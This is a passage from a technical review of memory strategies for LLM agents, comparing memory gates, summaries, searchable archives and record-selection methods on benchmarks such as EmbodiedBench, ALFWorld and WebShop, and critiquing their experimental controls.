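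The shares of observations stored don't rule out that the reinforcement-learning gate chose at random. On EB-ALFRED it kept between 36% and 43% of observations on every subset, whether the tasks were short or long. On EB-Habitat the share varied more, from 14% on Common Sense tasks to 46% on Long ones, so there the gate was at least responding to some difference between the subsets.

A window of recent steps would be another useful control, since it is the usual low-compute alternative. Over a 30-step episode, a gate that keeps 39% of observations has about six in memory on average, so the last six observations would be a fair match. *HiMe* (2026) made a similar comparison on a robot rearrangement task, with eight memory entries for each method. Actively managed memory achieved 80% task progress, compared with 64% for a window. MemCtrl's gate has no such result. In Yang and colleagues' robot-arm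 tasks, adding images from only the two previous steps confused models. A few extra images may therefore be enough to do harm, which would favour any method that shows the model fewer of them.

EmbodiedBench consists of test tasks, and Dorbala and Manocha don't describe a separate set for training the gates. They write that they trained the supervised gate "to overfit", meaning to fit its training examples as closely as possible. If those examples came from the tasks they later tested on, the gate could have learned which views mattered in those rooms, an advantage that a full history doesn't have.

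Judging by the paper's text, reinforcement learning may also have trained the part of the model that chooses actions, so the agent could have improved without remembering anything more useful. This is probably not the main explanation, because supervised training did not change how the model chose actions, and the supervised gate still beat the full history by 4.4 points on EB-ALFRED and 14.0 on EB-Habitat.

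### The September rerun

Eight months later, *Deploying Foundation Models for Embodied Navigation* (Dorbala and Manocha, 2026) reported new results for Qwen, this time averaged over three trials. Every variant scored lower than before.

| Memory | ALFRED, January | ALFRED, September | Habitat, January | Habitat, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 10.6% | 7.4% | 21.4% | 19.0% |
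| Supervised gate | 12.2% | 8.8% | 22.8% | 21.0% |
| Reinforcement-learning gate | 14.2% | 9.8% | 22.2% | 18.4% |

Success rates fell most on the Long subset. With the reinforcement-learning gate, they dropped from 24% to 8% on EB-ALFRED and from 18% to 11% on EB-Habitat. The new EB-ALFRED figure has a reported spread of ±3 points, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the earlier 24%. Dorbala and Manocha don't explain the change or say whether they kept the modified prompt and the matching of actions by name.

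Training the gate looks less valuable in the new results. On EB-Habitat, the reinforcement-learning gate did slightly worse than just asking the model. The supervised gate did better than asking the model in both environments, but only by 1.4 and 2.0 points.

The claimed average improvement has shrunk from about 16% to 6%. The abstract of an August PhD proposal, *Foundation Models as Priors for Embodied, Language-Guided Navigation* (Dorbala, 2026), also gives about 6%. Even 6% is generous, since the best gate gained 4.6 points over no memory on EB-ALFRED and 5.8 on EB-Habitat, and the no-memory scores still appear to come from the original benchmark. The September paper also claims a 20% gain on long instructions, but the largest gain on a Long subset in its table is 12 points.

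The new table has no row for a full history. A separate graph compares the supervised gate on EB-Habitat with an agent that stores everything, and Dorbala and Manocha report that the gate used less memory and performed better. The only full-history success rates are still those from January. The reinforcement-learning gate's new scores are higher than those by 2.0 points on EB-ALFRED, or five tasks, and by 9.6 points on EB-Habitat. The comparison is imperfect because a rerun might have lowered the full history's scores too. The gate's advantage on EB-Habitat is probably real for this model, whatever its cause, but its advantage on EB-ALFRED is too small to rely on.

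Both sets of results come from the same two researchers, and there appears to be no independent replication. *MemCompiler* (2026) compared its own method with five other memory systems on EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat, but MemCtrl was not one of them. The EmbodiedBench (2026) contest for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters would suit an independent test of MemCtrl. It covers EB-ALFRED, its rules allow teams to rewrite the agent's memory, and the final uses held-out tasks that a gate couldn't have been trained on.

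### How these scores compare with current models

Even with the gate, Qwen fails most tasks, and newer models do much better without one.

| Model | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reinforcement-learning gate, January | 14.2% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reinforcement-learning gate, September | 9.8% | 18.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 20% | Not reported |
| RoboBrain2.5-4B | 22% | Not reported |
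| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 69.0% |

The GPT-5.5 scores come from *RoboFoundry* (2026), and the InternVL3 and RoboBrain scores come from *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (Pan, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable, because the set-up affects them. *RoboFoundry* alone reports both 54.7% and 67.3% for GPT-5.5 on EB-Navigation, another part of the benchmark.

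A change of model can matter more than a memory gate. Yang and colleagues tested two versions of InternVL2.5-8B with the same agent software. The version with extra training on preferred and rejected answers scored 7.7% on EB-ALFRED and 22.0% on EB-Habitat, compared with 2.0% and 11.3% for the ordinary version. Those gains are about as large as the best ones in MemCtrl's January results.

For current small models, what the agent reads about its past can also matter as much as which images it keeps. Pan and colleagues varied only the feedback that three models received after a failure on EB-ALFRED. Repeating that the action had failed helped little. Explaining why it had failed raised success from 22% to 28% for RoboBrain2.5-4B, from 20% to 27% for MiMo-Embodied-7B and from 20% to 24% for InternVL3-8B. MemCtrl's gate can't produce such an explanation because it can only keep or discard an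 observation.

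## Do summaries and searchable archives beat a full history?

Summaries and searchable archives have beaten a full history in several tests, but mostly with small or old models, or under tight token limits. A strong model can do better with the full history when it has room to read all of it. In *Organize then Retrieve* (Hsu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 97.0% of ALFWorld games with a full history and no token limit, and 73.9% with the paper's archive and a limit of 2,200 tokens.

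A memory gate such as MemCtrl's permanently discards the observations it rejects. With an archive, the model reads a summary while the program keeps the original where the agent can look it up. Suppose an agent searching for an apple finds a mug in cabinet 2. Its summary might be "cabinets 1 to 3 searched, no apple", while the archive still contains the line about the mug. If the agent later needs a mug, it can retrieve that line instead of walking back to check the cabinets. But the summary doesn't mention the mug, so nothing in it would prompt the agent to search the archive.

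### Closing finished subgoals

HiAgent (Hu et al., 2024) has the model set a subgoal before it acts. While the agent works on that subgoal, its prompt contains every action and observation since the subgoal began. When the model judges that the subgoal is finished, another model call condenses those records into a one-line summary that includes whether the agent achieved the subgoal. The agent's memory then consists of each finished subgoal with its summary, followed by the current subgoal with its detailed records. The model can also have the program replace a summary with the full records, for example to find out why an old subgoal failed.

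Hu and colleagues compared HiAgent with a full history on five tasks, using GPT-4 Turbo and a limit of 30 steps.

| Task | Success, full history | Success, HiAgent | Change in context length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (arranging blocks) | 30% | 60% | −33% |
| Gripper (carrying objects between rooms) | 50% | 50% | −50% |
| Tyreworld (changing a car tyre) | 10% | 60% | −26% |
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 10% | 30% | −33% |
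| Jericho (text adventures) | 5% | 10% | −33% |
| Average | 21% | 42% | −35% |

Run time fell by 19% despite the extra calls for summaries, partly because the agent needed fewer steps (22.6 on average instead of 26.4).

A shorter context doesn't explain these gains well. The success rate rose 50 points on Tyreworld, where the context shrank the least, and didn't change on Gripper, where it shrank the most. Mistakes left in the history may matter more. On Blocksworld, fewer than 10% of the full-history agent's actions were executable after step 20, while HiAgent stayed above 80%. One would expect this gap if the model copies the invalid commands still in its context.

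HiAgent changes planning as well as memory, because the agent has to set subgoals. To separate these effects, Hu and colleagues used Tyreworld to test a version that set subgoals but kept every detail in the prompt. They also tested HiAgent with parts removed.

| Version | Success | Progress towards the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 10% | 39.3% | 28.4 |
| Full history with subgoals | 40% | 67.4% | 22.8 |
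| HiAgent | 60% | 75.8% | 19.0 |
| HiAgent, no reopening | 50% | 76.9% | 21.2 |
| HiAgent, no written summaries | 30% | 68.2% | 24.2 |
| HiAgent, neither | 30% | 62.4% | 26.2 |

Subgoals alone account for 30 of the 50 points gained, and changing the memory adds the other 20. Whether hiding the details helps seems to depend on the quality of the summary. When the program kept only the last observation from each finished subgoal instead of a written summary, the agent did worse than when it set subgoals and kept everything.

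HiAgent's success rate on Tyreworld fell 10 points when it could no longer reopen old subgoals. This is the most direct evidence that the archive itself is useful, but it is weak. Every Tyreworld success rate is a multiple of 10, which suggests that there were only ten tasks, so the drop may come from a single task. Average progress was slightly higher without reopening. Hu and colleagues' significance tests compare HiAgent with the full history, not with its reduced versions.

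### Notes in folders

HORMA, the system from Hsu and colleagues, uses separate models for storage and search. A memory manager saves every raw action and observation in a dated folder. It also writes short notes, sorts them into files, and links each note to the raw records it is based on. A retrieval agent searches the files with ordinary commands for listing a folder, finding a word or opening a file, and picks out the notes that seem relevant. The model that chooses the actions reads those notes along with the current observation.

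Hsu and colleagues trained a small retrieval agent, Qwen 3.5 4B, with reinforcement learning. Its reward is

J = |C ∩ E| / |C ∪ E|,

where C is the text that it selected and E is the text that it should have selected. If three passages are relevant and the agent selects four, two of them correct, it earns 2/5. Had it selected only the two correct ones, it would have earned 2/3, so the reward discourages padding. It also judges the search directly, without waiting to see whether the whole task succeeds. This requires data in which someone has marked the relevant passages. Hsu and colleagues used 1,089 questions about long conversations, then applied the trained agent to ALFWorld unchanged.

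In the main ALFWorld results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts, manages the memory and searches it. The table gives the success rate on 134 games.

| Memory | Limit of 1,950 tokens | Limit of 2,200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Sliding window of recent steps | 29.1% | 70.1% |
| HiAgent | 27.0% | 64.9% |
| ReSum (summaries of the history) | 18.7% | 71.6% |
| HORMA | 56.7% | 73.9% |

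HORMA had a large lead at the smaller limit, but at the larger one it completed only five more games than the sliding window, which needs no extra model calls. HiAgent did slightly worse than the sliding window at both limits, so its success with GPT-4 Turbo did not carry over to this test.

The limits are artificial, since episodes without one used 1,588 to 3,435 tokens (median 2,172), which any current model can read. About half would have fitted within the larger limit, so it is odd that the agent completed only 34.3% of the games with truncation. The limit may also have applied to the instructions and examples in the prompt, which would leave less room for the history.

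HORMA's results also vary a lot between types of task. With 2,200 tokens, it completed 20 of the 21 games that involve cooling an object, while the sliding window completed three. With 1,950 tokens, HORMA completed one, which suggests that 2,200 tokens was only just enough to fit something essential to these games. The sliding window did better than HORMA on four of the six types. It completed 15 of the 17 games with two objects to deliver, while HORMA completed eight.

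The trained retrieval agent did worse than Claude. Training raised its success rate at the larger limit from 40.3% to 64.9%, a big gain given that it trained only on conversations, but the rate was still below the sliding window's. Searching also adds work, as HORMA made 4.4 retrieval calls per game action with Claude as the retrieval agent.

### Lost information or removed noise?

Hsu and colleagues improve the memory manager by comparing two attempts at the same task, one with the full raw history and one with HORMA's notes. They sort the tasks where the results differ into two groups:

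- The full history succeeds and the notes fail. They take this as a sign that the notes lost information.
- The notes succeed and the full history fails. They take this as a sign that the notes removed something distracting.

An LLM then reads both attempts and turns its explanation of the difference into an instruction for the memory manager. Cases of lost information led to instructions to keep exact names, such as "mug 1" instead of "a mug", and to record which containers are open. Cases of removed noise led to instructions to write down a target object's location immediately and to flag repeated failed actions. These instructions raised HORMA's success rate on ALFWorld from 51.5% to 73.9%, a much larger gain than HORMA's lead over the sliding window.

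The method seems to work as a practical way to find missing information, but it is weaker as evidence about causes. A model can fail a game on one attempt and complete it on the next with the same memory, and the sorting would still assign a cause. The prompts also supply the answer in advance. When the notes succeed and the full history fails, the "main hypothesis" in the LLM's prompt is that the raw history was too long.

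Lost information appears to be a far bigger problem than noise on ALFWorld. The full history failed only four of the 134 games, so removing noise could have rescued at most four. HORMA failed 35 games at the larger limit, including at least 31 that the full history completed.

The balance is different for much longer records. Hsu and colleagues also tested HORMA on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two sets of questions about long conversations.

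| Test | Length of the full history | Score, full history | Score, HORMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | About 2,200 tokens | 97.0% | 73.9% |
| LoCoMo | Over 20,000 tokens | 55.9% | 51.6% |
| LongMemEval | Over 100,000 tokens | 20.4% | 55.9% |

HORMA goes from 23 points behind to 35 points ahead as the history gets longer. Length may not account for all of this change, because the tests also differ in task, from answering questions about a conversation to searching a kitchen. Even so, on LongMemEval, simply truncating the history to 50,000 tokens raised the score to 34.1%, which is hard to explain unless the full record was hurting performance.

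An archive also depends on the model that writes its notes. When the small Qwen model managed the memory for LoCoMo, the score was 21.0% with Qwen searching and 23.3% with Claude searching. A better search could not make up for badly organised notes, even though the raw records were still available. *Training-Free Hierarchical Working Memory for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) also finds that small models struggle to retain and reuse the facts they need, and that free-form summaries make this worse. So although small models have the most to gain from a shorter prompt, they may need a larger model to write it.

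### An index the agent writes itself

In Memex, the system that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MEMEX(RL)*, describe, one model does the acting, storing and searching. It has two memory commands:

- *CompressExperience* stores records under names the model chooses, such as "ctx_locations", and replaces the working history with a short summary and a list of those names.
- *ReadExperience* fetches a record by name and adds it to the prompt.

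The model can write a record in its own words or have the program copy a passage exactly. The model marks the passage by quoting a few words from its start, middle and end. Copying is safer for details such as object names, where one wrong character makes a command fail.

The program shows the model its current token count at every step but leaves it to decide when to compress. Reinforcement learning teaches it to do this well. The reward is

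R = R_task − P_context − P_redundancy − P_format,

where the penalties cover an oversized context, repeated identical commands and badly formatted commands. If C_t is the length of the working context at step *t*, τ is the allowed length and T is the number of steps, the first penalty is

P_context = min(1, Σ max(0, C_t − τ) / (τT)).

With τ set to 8,000 tokens, an agent whose context is 10,000 tokens for ten steps of a 50-step episode incurs a penalty of 20,000/400,000, or 0.05. This is small if completing the task earns 1, although the prompt includes a warning that a penalty can cancel out the model's success. The small penalty may explain why the trained agent's context still peaked above 8,000 tokens.

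Wang and colleagues changed ALFWorld so that the agent would need its archive. They hid the list of accepted commands and moved the furniture list from the opening observation to the output of the "look" command, which worked only once per episode. They also cut every summary to 300 tokens, too short for the long location names in this version of the game. After compressing its context, the agent therefore had to fetch the names from the archive before it could go anywhere.

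| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 24.2% | 85.6% |
| Peak working context | 16,934 tokens | 9,634 tokens |
| Compressions per episode | About 6.5 | About 3 |
| Records fetched per episode | About 1 | 6 to 7 |

The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, learned to compress less often and fetch records much more often. This is good evidence that it learned to use the archive, but Wang and colleagues don't compare Memex with a full history. Training would improve an agent at ALFWorld whatever its memory, as it did for Feng and colleagues' agents that read a plain text history. A fair test of Memex would train the same model on the same modified games with a full history. The modifications might even favour the full history, since an agent that keeps the furniture list doesn't have to fetch it.

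Wang and colleagues also prove that Memex can match the best possible full-history agent, assuming that the summary and a limited number of fetched records always contain everything the decision depends on. Together, the summary and records are again a sufficient statistic, with part of it in storage. The hard part is writing a summary that meets this condition. They also prove that the working context is no longer than the summary plus the records fetched at the current step. In the actual program, however, fetched records and new observations stay in the prompt until the next compression, so the context can grow well beyond this limit.

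### Eight learned tokens on top of the history

*Memorilla* stores each turn of a game as an embedding. Before every action, a module compares the current observation with the stored turns and produces eight "memory tokens" for Qwen3-4B, the model that plays the game. These tokens are lists of numbers that the model processes like words, although they don't correspond to any text. Reinforcement learning trains the module and leaves Qwen3-4B unchanged.

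In the TextWorld experiments, the model still reads its full history, with the eight memory tokens placed before it. The experiments therefore test whether a learned summary helps a model use a history it already has, and they can't show that the history is unnecessary.

| Memory | Average success | Games won at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 18.6% | 25.0% |
| Full history and untrained memory tokens | 15.3% | 22.5% |
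| Full history and trained memory tokens | 24.2% | 37.5% |

The untrained version shows that extra tokens alone don't help. In one game, the agent with only a full history circled through rooms it had already explored, while the agent with trained memory reached the goal. An agent that made perfect use of its full history would not need the trained memory, because the history already lists every room it has visited.

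The evidence has several weaknesses. The test used 40 games, ten of them duplicates, with three attempts at each. The 5.6-point lead is about seven of the 120 attempts, or roughly one standard error if the attempts were independent. In half of the games, which came from the longer tiers, the memory covered only the last four five-turn blocks.

Histories level off below the 4,096-token limit in the medium and hard games, but across all games, 71% of attempts with a full history ran out of tokens, compared with 58% of those with trained memory. Running out of tokens ends an attempt, so the full-history agent might have won some of the games it failed if the limit had been higher. The limit was 16,000 tokens during training.

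The trained tokens may also act as general advice on how to play, such as "try a new exit", regardless of what the agent has seen. Feeding the trained module meaningless embeddings is one way to check. This lowered the score on a fact-checking test by 5.9 points, so the stored content mattered there, but the TextWorld experiments did not include this control.

In its question-answering tests, *Memorilla* replaces the text with 16 memory tokens. It scored 84.3% on the fact-checking test, compared with 80.4% for a model that read all the source documents, and used 108 times fewer tokens to represent them. However, its memory module, unlike the model that read the documents, had trained on examples from the same benchmark.

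### A summary trained from scratch

*Memo* (Gupta, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) avoids that imbalance by training both agents from scratch with the same method. Each agent is a simulated robot with a camera that has to find one object after another in the same house. An agent that remembers where it saw a banana an hour ago can go straight there when someone asks for it.

Memo is a transformer, the type of neural network that LLMs use, but it contains no language model. It learned everything from this task, and its input consists of camera images and position readings. The result therefore shows whether an agent can learn to compress its own experience without losing what it needs, but not how well a pretrained LLM handles a long prompt.

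After every 256 steps, the network produces 32 summary tokens and loses access to the observations they summarise. It keeps the older summaries, so after 32,000 steps it has 4,000 summary tokens in place of 32,000 observations. It has no archive to search. The network learns what to put in the summaries because the reward for finding later objects adjusts the weights that produce them. MemCtrl's gate has no such direct link between a stored observation and its later use.

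In houses that neither agent had seen before, Memo's success rate averaged 7.5% higher than the full-history agent's. An agent that could not look back at its earlier searches in the house did much worse than both, so the task needs memory. In a simple grid game where the agent has to find a hidden key and door, Memo and the full-history agent tied.

Part of Memo's lead comes from the length of the tests. Both agents trained on runs of 4,096 steps and kept improving until about step 10,000 of the test. Both then got worse, but the full-history agent's success rate fell further. When Gupta and colleagues continued training on runs four times as long, the full-history agent improved a lot, though its best success rate was still below Memo's. The full-history agent also maintained its performance to at least twice the length it had trained on, while Memo's began to decline at 1.5 times.

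Memo did best with 32 tokens per summary, worse with 16 and worst with 64. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the longest summaries stored redundant information and fitted the training length too closely. Keeping old summaries helped, since a version that passed on only the newest one had a success rate about 5% lower.

Gupta and colleagues also deleted the oldest part of each agent's memory once it reached the equivalent of 6,000 steps. The full-history agent's performance fell sharply, while Memo's held steady or rose slightly. Some of the full-history agent's decline may have occurred because the program did not renumber the positions of the remaining observations, which Gupta and colleagues note existing methods can fix.

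### Weak models and tight limits

Among the LLM systems, only HiAgent and the Memorilla module beat a full history in a game or simulator. HiAgent used GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, and the Memorilla module used a 4-billion-parameter model limited to 4,096 tokens. HORMA used a much stronger model, but it outperformed other memories on ALFWorld only because of the token limit. Memex has not been compared with a full history.

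These results don't show whether an archive would beat a full history when a strong model works through a very long episode that fits entirely in its context window. HORMA's score on LongMemEval suggests that it could. ALFWorld can't settle the question, because its histories are so short that a strong model has little trouble with them.

Keeping an archive also costs money and time, because summarising old text changes the prompt and interrupts prompt caching, and writing and searching the notes takes further calls. On ALFWorld, HORMA makes more than four extra calls per action to avoid rereading a history of about 2,200 tokens.

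## For the same amount of memory, does it matter what is kept?

The choice of records matters a lot when the memory is very small, when the agent must track several things at once, or when many stored records are wrong. In other cases, simple rules such as keeping the newest records have worked about as well as elaborate ones. In one test, deleting records at random also worked about as well.

MemCtrl's results don't show whether its gate improved performance because of which records it kept or only because it kept fewer. Other studies come closer to isolating the effect of selection, because they compare memories that have the same size limit but are filled in different ways.

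### Sorting records by purpose

*MemArbiter* describes a memory for use within one episode. At each step, a language model works out the agent's current subgoal and progress, then breaks the newest observation and result into short records of five kinds. The table gives examples for the task of putting a clean apple in the fridge.

| Kind of record | Example | How the program updates it |
|---|---|---|
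| Goal | Put a clean apple in the fridge | Keeps it until the agent achieves it |
| Task state | At the sink, holding an apple | Replaces it with the latest state |
| Constraint | The apple must be clean before it goes in the fridge | Merges duplicates and revises it if it stops applying |
| Past attempt | Opened cabinet 1, found nothing | Adds each new attempt to the list |
| Reference fact | There is a mug on the countertop | Merges duplicates and corrects outdated facts |

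Each record has a full form and a brief form, a short cue built from a template. Before every action, the program shows each record in full, shows its brief form or hides it. The choice depends on how much the agent currently needs that kind of record, how relevant the individual record is, and how the program showed it at the previous step. For example, the program might hide the record of cabinet 1 while the agent cleans the apple and bring it back if the agent has to search again. One step of low relevance is not enough to remove an important record. Goals and constraints don't fade until the agent has met them or they no longer apply.

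The main test ran the open model Qwen3.6-27B on 134 unseen ALFWorld games, with a limit of 50 steps. It compared MemArbiter with two simpler memories under the same token limit. One kept the newest records, and the other used BM25, a standard search formula, to find the observations that best matched the words of the goal, the previous action and the latest observation.

| Memory | Token limit | Success | Two-object games won | Failed actions repeated immediately |
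|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest records | 500 | 50.8% | 0 of 17 | 80.8% |
| Keyword retrieval | 500 | 61.9% | 0 of 17 | 47.1% |
| MemArbiter | 500 | 82.8% | 10 of 17 | 26.7% |
| Newest records | 750 | 52.2% | 0 of 17 | 82.8% |
| Keyword retrieval | 750 | 67.2% | 0 of 17 | 52.1% |
| MemArbiter | 750 | 92.5% | 12 of 17 | 20.7% |

The biggest difference is in games with two objects to deliver. The agent has to remember that it has delivered the first mug, where it put that mug, and where it saw another one. It won none of these games with either of the simpler memories.

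The last column covers only the games in which all three agents made at least one failed action (29 games at 500 tokens and 32 at 750). The agent that kept the newest records repeated its failed action about four times out of five. Its memory would normally have included the failure, so having the record in the prompt was evidently not enough to prevent repeats. The agent may have been copying its own mistake, as in the experiments that inserted errors into an agent's history. MemArbiter gives past attempts more room after a failure, but their share of the memory rose only from 29.4% to 32.7%, so this is unlikely to be the main reason for its lower rate of repeats.

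MemArbiter's parts seem to depend on one another. With 500 tokens, success fell from 82.8% to 67.2% when the program put all the records in one pool, and to 65.7% when it gave each kind of record a fixed share of the space. When it chose each record's form without regard to the previous step, success fell to 73.9%, although this version had won slightly more games by step 15. The two weakest versions won only five to seven more games than keyword retrieval. They presumably still used the language model to write the records, so the extra model calls alone don't explain MemArbiter's lead.

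MemArbiter also led when GPT-5.4 chose the actions and Qwen still managed the memory. It completed 83.6% of games, compared with 73.1% for keeping the newest records and 70.9% for keyword retrieval. After 15 steps, the three methods had been within two points of each other. Early in an episode there is little to leave out, so every memory contains much the same information.

Each figure comes from a single run. MemArbiter also needs extra model calls at every step, which the token limit doesn't count. The test had no full-history agent, although ALFWorld histories seldom exceed about 3,000 tokens and would often have fit in the model's 4,096-token window. The results therefore show that sorting beats two simple ways of filling 500 tokens, but they don't show whether it beats keeping the full history.

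### A second test of the same memories

*MemCredit* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the same model, games and limits, and added several other memory methods. One retrieves records by similar meaning instead of matching words, and another picks records that fit the agent's current state. The paper's own method, also called MemCredit, predicts how much each record will help. The table gives success rates from both studies.

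| Memory | 500 tokens, original | 500 tokens, repeat | 750 tokens, original | 750 tokens, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest records | 50.8% | 57.5% | 52.2% | 65.7% |
| Keyword retrieval | 61.9% | 65.7% | 67.2% | 81.3% |
| Retrieval by meaning | Not tested | 71.6% | Not tested | 83.6% |
| Match to current state | Not tested | 76.1% | Not tested | 85.1% |
| MemArbiter | 82.8% | 82.8% | 92.5% | 85.8% |
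| MemCredit | Not tested | 86.6% | Not tested | 90.3% |

At 500 tokens, MemArbiter won 111 games in both the original study and the repeat, and led keyword retrieval by at least 17 points each time. At 750 tokens, its lead was 25 points in the original but 4.5 in the repeat. Guo and colleagues found that tiny differences in the graphics processor's arithmetic can shift a single run's success rate by up to three points either way, even with the same settings, so the 4.5-point lead is uncertain.

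The simpler memories also won some two-object games this time. Keyword retrieval won six of the 17 with a 500-token limit and nine with a 750-token limit, while keeping the newest records won seven and eight. Their complete failure in the original test must therefore have come partly from its set-up. One possible reason for the difference is that Guo and colleagues showed every agent the result of its previous action without counting it towards the limit. MemArbiter won 11 of these games at each limit, so the results still favour choosing carefully what to keep.

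The two studies' results for GPT-5.4 also differ. In the repeat, keyword retrieval with 500 tokens won slightly more games than MemCredit when GPT-5.4 chose the actions, but MemCredit won more with the other three models. A strong model may make up for poorly chosen records, for example by searching again, but MemArbiter's GPT-5.4 result suggests otherwise.

WebShop, a simulated online shop, gives a cleaner comparison because Guo and colleagues report how many tokens each memory actually used. The agent has to find a product that meets a customer's requirements and is scored from 0 to 1.

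| Memory | Average memory tokens per decision | Score on 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated history | 599 | 0.356 |
| Keyword retrieval | 597 | 0.407 |
| Retrieval by meaning | 597 | 0.451 |
| Priority to past failures | 596 | 0.486 |
| Match to current state | 578 | 0.524 |
| MemArbiter | 428 | 0.586 |
| MemCredit | 152 | 0.612 |

The first four memories are nearly the same size, so the 0.13-point spread between them comes from what they contain. MemCredit got the best score with about a quarter as many tokens. The shorter prompt could explain part of that result, but not the differences among the first four.

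A test on robots also found that what is kept matters less as the memory grows. *Divide-and-Remember* (2026) compared its method with three others on RoboMME, a set of robot tasks that require memory. All four used the same robot control model and the same number of memory tokens.

| Memory size | *Divide-and-Remember* | Best of the other three | Worst of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 38.6% | 32.2% | 17.9% |
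| 128 tokens | 49.0% | 36.5% | 32.8% |
| 256 tokens | 50.1% | 42.9% | 32.5% |
| 512 tokens | 46.4% | 44.5% | 36.1% |

Without any memory, the robot's success rate averaged about 18% over the 16 tasks, so the worst way of filling 64 tokens was no better than having no memory. The new method's lead over the next-best method fell from 12.5 points at 128 tokens to 1.9 at 512, but the gap between the best and worst methods was still ten points at 512.

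### Testing one record at a time

To find out which records matter, Guo and colleagues returned an ALFWorld game to an earlier moment and had the agent choose its next action twice, once with a record in its memory and once without it. The record's credit is the outcome with it minus the outcome without it.

The outcome is 1 if the action wins the game, −1 if the simulator rejects the action or the action repeats a failed one, and 0 for any other valid action. Suppose the agent tried to clean an apple at the countertop a few steps ago and failed. If it walks to the sink when it can see the record of that failure (outcome 0) and repeats the attempt when it can't (outcome −1), the record gets a credit of 1.

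In 1,041 such tests from 45 tasks, 86.9% of the records made no measurable difference. This probably overstates how many records an agent could do without. Walking to the right cabinet and walking to the wrong one both score 0, so a record that only improves the agent's route counts as making no difference. The test also measures effects only one step ahead and removes one record at a time. If two records both contain the mug's location, removing either one changes nothing.

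Records mattered most after failures, where their average credit was 0.176, compared with 0.029 elsewhere. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, which penalises repeated failures but not aimless walking.

A record's similarity to the current situation was almost uncorrelated with its credit (−0.011). This may be why keyword retrieval did badly at the smaller limit. The line most like the current observation is often a near-copy of it, so retrieving that line adds little to what the agent can already see.

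MemCredit trains a small statistical model to predict a record's credit from features such as its age, its type and how much it overlaps with records already chosen. It then fills the memory by repeatedly adding the record with the highest predicted credit per token. The predictions are rough, with a rank correlation of 0.22 with the measured credits, but MemCredit still had the highest success rate at both limits with Qwen3.6. Its lead over MemArbiter was five games at 500 tokens and six at 750, which is too small to establish that predicting credit works better than sorting by purpose.

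### A state record or a longer history?

The list of visited and unvisited places in *RLiD* is part of a larger state record, which also includes where the agent is, what it is holding, what it found in each place and which operations, such as cleaning, it has completed. Ordinary code builds this record from the simulator's messages. Unlike MemArbiter, this approach needs no extra model calls, but programmers have to write the code for each environment.

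The researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B with two or six steps of history, with and without this record. The table gives success rates on 134 unseen ALFWorld games.

| History | No state record | State record |
|---|---|---|
| Last two steps | 77.6% | 97.8% |
| Last six steps | 93.3% | 98.5% |

The table makes the record look more useful than it was. The researchers warn that the runs without it used an earlier version of their software, which presented the history and the list of commands differently. In the matched comparison described earlier, the two-step agent reached 91.8% without the record, so the record accounts for 6.0 points of the 20.2-point gap and the software changes account for the other 14.2.

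Comparisons within a column are safer. Four more steps of history added 15.7 points without the record, but only 0.7 points, or one game, with it. The record evidently contained most of what the agent would otherwise have learned from those steps. The researchers did not rerun the six-step agent without the record, and that agent might have needed the record less. They also don't report prompt lengths, so this is not strictly a comparison at equal size.

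The record also sped up learning. After 40 rounds of training, the two-step agent completed 79.9% of games with the record and 52.2% without it in the matched runs. The agent with six steps and the record had reached 44.0% by then, but it caught up later. The longer history may have made learning harder, but one pair of runs is weak evidence.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to write commands by imitating successful games. It completed all 134 unseen games with the record and 90.5% of them without it.

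### Choosing which past episodes to keep

*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* tests the same question on an experience bank, using a method called TraceRetain. The agent, GPT-5-mini, plays a series of ALFWorld games and stores one entry after each. Before a new game, the program retrieves up to five entries whose task descriptions are most similar to the new game's.

Once the bank has more than 50 entries, TraceRetain gives each a score,

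s = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … ,

and deletes the lowest. Each φ is a feature of the entry, such as whether the episode succeeded, how old the entry is, how often the program has retrieved it, whether it duplicates another, and whether it seemed to help in later games. The weights *w* set how much each feature counts. One version uses weights chosen by hand. The other tries many sets of weights on 20 games, keeps the best, and searches for better ones near them.

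The next table gives the number of games won in ordinary series and in a series where three of every four entries were planted failures. The first column is the average of two series.

| Bank | Ordinary, 100 games | Ordinary, 200 games | Planted failures, 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 182 | 88 |
| Unlimited | 97.5 | 192 | 95 |
| Newest 50 entries | 96.0 | 190 | 94 |
| TraceRetain, weights set by hand | 97.5 | 190 | 96 |
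| TraceRetain, tuned weights | 96.0 | 192 | 97 |

In the ordinary series, having a bank clearly helped, but the choice of entries made no detectable difference. With entries deleted at random, the agent won 96 games in each series of 100. MemCtrl lacked this random-deletion control, although here it applies to past episodes instead of observations from the current one. The agent already wins 86 games without a bank, which leaves little room for one method to beat another. ALFWorld also repeats its six kinds of task so often that almost any 50 entries will include a useful example.

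To plant failures, the program added three false entries after every real one, each with the same task description but a failed sequence of actions. The researchers then measured precision, the share of retrieved entries that came from a successful episode of the same kind with the same object or destination.

| Bank | Precision, ordinary series | Precision, planted failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 20.2% | 12.4% |
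| Newest 50 entries | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| TraceRetain, weights set by hand | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| TraceRetain, tuned weights | 16.9% | 16.6% |

Keeping the newest 50 entries worked badly by this measure because they covered only the last 12 or 13 games, and about 37 of the 50 were false. TraceRetain avoided the problem by giving failures a low score. The test was easy for TraceRetain because the researchers planted the kind of entry that its score penalises.

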